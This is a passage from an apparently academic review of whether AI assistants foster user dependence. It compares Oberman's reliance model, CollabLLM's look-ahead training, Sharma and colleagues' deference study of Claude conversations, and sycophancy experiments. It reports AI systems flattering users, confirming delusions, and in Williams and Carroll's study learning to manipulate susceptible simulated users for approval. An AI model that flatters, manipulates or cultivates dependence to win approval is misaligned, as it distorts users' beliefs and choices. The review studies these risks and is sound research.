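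Oberman's accounting gives credit to a benevolent adviser. If the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway, the person loses nothing in practice, and the credit exactly cancels the measured loss. But the value the person could guarantee against a hostile adviser has still fallen to 1 − ε. Oberman regards this as a real loss of control, because the person could not resist if the adviser stopped being benevolent. The view has a precedent in republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used.

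Sharma and colleagues use a different standard, under which deferring to an AI is harmful when it leads people to false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation does not necessarily harm someone in this sense. By this standard, a person who increasingly relies on an accurate adviser to pursue their own goals may be better off.

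The disagreement matters most if the adviser can change, for example when a company updates it or starts rewarding it for something else. Oberman's guarantee holds ε fixed, so the person keeps following a newly hostile adviser as often as before. People may do better when bad advice fails visibly. The rock–paper–scissors players became more likely to reject the algorithm's advice after losing with it. But a person who relies on an adviser for investments or medical choices may not see the failure for years, and by then may be unable to reverse the decision.

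## Conversational assistants trained on the next reply or the whole conversation

In Oberman's model, an adviser cultivates reliance only if it values approval in later rounds. Whether assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude have a similar incentive depends partly on how much of an interaction their training scores. Training usually scores one reply at a time. Some researchers have extended the score to the rest of the conversation, but a person might come to depend on an assistant over months, much longer than a conversation lasts.

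### Scoring a single reply

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies to the same message. A second program, the preference model, learns from these comparisons to score any reply, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring replies. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on text generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

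The preference model's input includes the conversation so far but not what comes after the reply. If each reply counts as one step, this training aims at a one-step policy. Raters can still add some foresight, because they may prefer a good question when they imagine the better answer it will lead to. But they have to guess how the conversation would continue. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) say in *CollabLLM* that models trained this way tend to answer directly even when they should first find out what the user wants.

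### Scoring what comes next

CollabLLM is a training method that scores a reply by the conversation that follows it. Let m be the reply, h the conversation before it and g the user's goal. The reply's score is

E[ R(h, m, later turns | g) ],

where R is a score for the whole conversation and E is the average over the ways it might continue. The method estimates this average in four steps:

1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
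2. Another language model plays the user, whose goal the assistant cannot see, and the two continue for up to w more turns.
3. A program scores the result. It adds a measure of the final product's quality to a rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length.
4. After several such simulations, training makes the replies with the highest average scores more likely.

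The window w serves the same purpose as a discount factor, but with a sharp cut-off, so only turns inside the window can affect the score. When w is 0, the program applies the same measures to the reply alone.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. The original model immediately writes a program that also removes punctuation and common words. The user objects, but the final program is still wrong. The CollabLLM version first asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors, and its final program passes every test.

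In an invented example, raters give the immediate program 0.7 for helpfulness and the question 0.3, but the ranking can reverse if they score the finished conversation instead. A program that suits the user from the start scores 1, and one that needs corrections scores 0.6. Asking first leads to a suitable program but loses 0.1 for the additional reading, so it scores 0.9. If the assistant's first guess is right half the time, writing immediately scores 0.8 on average, so asking is better. Asking remains better as long as the guess is right less than 75% of the time. If a clearer request raises the chance above that, the question wastes the user's time.

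Wu and colleagues' actual scores followed a similar pattern. A language model that judged helpfulness rated the immediate program higher, while the question scored much higher with a window of two or three turns. But on the full set of measures, the question already scored slightly higher at w = 0, because it was shorter and more engaging. Part of the reversal therefore came from changing what the score measured, and looking ahead widened the gap.

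### What CollabLLM gained

Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it with simulated users on three tasks. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask follow-up questions. The table shows one of the four versions they trained.

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the target article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
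| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard mathematics problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity on the document task (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The reported 18.5% average improvement on the tasks is relative to the better baseline. The absolute gains are about two to four points. The large rise in interactivity is less informative, because the training reward included a language model's rating of engagement.

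Wu and colleagues also varied the window on the document task, which provides the most direct evidence for looking ahead. Training with windows of one to three turns gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than training with w = 0. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of planning than Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, since the measures stayed the same and only the horizon changed. But language models played the users in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect skill at handling simulated users.

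The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered directly in only 72% of clear cases, down from 90%.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns, without knowing which it was, and rated the result from 1 to 10. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. The assistant told to ask questions was slower than CollabLLM, and one user complained that it kept asking the same ones.

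These results suggest that the trained assistant asked more useful questions, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because no group of people used a model trained on the same measures with w = 0. The writers also judged their own documents, and answering thoughtful questions may have made them think better of the result.

Unlike other planning advisers, CollabLLM also does not model changes in a person's trust or ability to write alone. The simulated user's goal stays fixed, and a question is valuable because it reveals that goal to the assistant. Conversations in the study lasted about 28 minutes on average, including breaks, which is too short to measure reliance over months. Over that time, someone who enjoys being asked good questions might learn to plan their own writing, or might no longer start writing without the assistant.

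### Deference in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for the potential for three kinds of harm, on four levels from none to severe. They rated potential rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does afterwards.

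| Potential harm | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% |

The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In many conversations about personal decisions, users asked for complete messages to send to a partner or relative and accepted them with little or no change.

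Sharma and colleagues rated dependence separately. At the moderate level, a person has difficulty functioning without the AI and feels distress when it is unavailable. At the severe level, the person cannot get through the day without it. In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations they examined at these levels, the user had no working support from other people, so the AI may have been making up for support the user already lacked.

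The language model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are rough. A more basic limit is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether the people who deferred or described themselves as dependent had become more dependent through use.

Users also often start the process themselves. They ask what to do, receive an instruction and return for the next one. Some later regret it. In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the AI had drafted. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of such actions received fewer positive ratings than average, but those with only the potential for harm did not. Approval given before users see the consequences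 can therefore be a misleading training signal.

### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too readily. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

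In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI endorsed the user's behaviour and the other disapproved of it. The table gives the difference between the flattering and disapproving versions.

| Rating after the conversation | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| How far the user was in the right | +1.03 points | +25% |
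| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.43 | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |

All the ratings used seven-point scales except trust, which ran from 0 to 7. According to the preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the second version was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The difference may therefore arise partly because condemnation drives people away. The word "dependence" in the title is also stronger than the measurements support, since participants only said how likely they were to return.

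Such ratings are also a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, the proportion who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, but the researchers detected no change in trust or willingness to return. A developer who monitored only satisfaction could miss a substantial increase in the AI's influence.

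### Three weeks of advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Those with an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks.

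People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral AI (p = 0.034). The difference is small, about 0.19 standard deviations, but condemnation cannot explain it. It appeared early and persisted, so the trial does not show that it kept growing.

People's sense of being understood by the AI did rise slightly with both the flattering and the neutral version, and faster with the flattering one, even though the system erased the chat history after each conversation. Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study likewise found that people became more willing to take advice from a model that kept no memory of them. This kind of attachment is not inevitable, however. In a three-week study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion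 Chatbot Use* (2025), people felt less drawn to a chatbot over time and told it less about themselves.

Users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues registered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The trial could not measure whether people would come back voluntarily, because their conversations were scheduled. A separate experiment came a little closer by letting 500 people choose which style to continue with after short conversations with all three. The flattering style was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Letting people repeatedly choose, over months, whether to use an AI at all would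 measure reliance better.

Studies that let people decide how much to talk have the opposite weakness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes earlier research in which people who spent longer with a chatbot reported slightly more emotional dependence on it. Longer use may have caused the dependence, or people who already felt dependent may have talked for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also argues that heavy use alone cannot explain how chatbots affect people.

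### Whether training is the cause

People defer to assistants, and many prefer flattering ones, but this does not show that training on approval produced the behaviour they respond to. Sharma and colleagues tested part of that claim with a preference model built to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the AI to take over a judgment or confirm a doubtful belief, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which replies the preference model scored highest.

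Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of harmful ones. On these prompts, the preference model neither strongly favoured deference nor penalised it. The test used one company's model, so other training systems might behave differently, and its automatic grader was noisy.

In more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. New models came out at about that time, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

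Experiments with simulated users provide clearer evidence that feedback can have this effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users while treating the others properly, even when only 2% were susceptible. The study did not measure how often training on approval leads to manipulation in products that real people use.

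Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, write that several leading developers already test for harmful side effects before release. They still call for preference models that explicitly reward replies for supporting users' own judgment, and for training that counts long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues doubt that developers will make such changes unprompted, since flattery attracts users. They suggest that regulators require tests for flattery before release.

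Even if training on approval causes flattery, the assistant may not be planning for users to return. Oberman's adviser has to give up some approval at first, but Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies higher straight away. Training that scored one reply at a time could therefore produce flattery, with return visits as a side effect. Evidence of planning would be replies that people like less at first but that make them rely on the assistant more later. CollabLLM's clarifying question similarly scores lower for helpfulness at first but leads to a better program later, though its purpose is to finish the user's task. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether an assistant would give up approval at first to build dependence.
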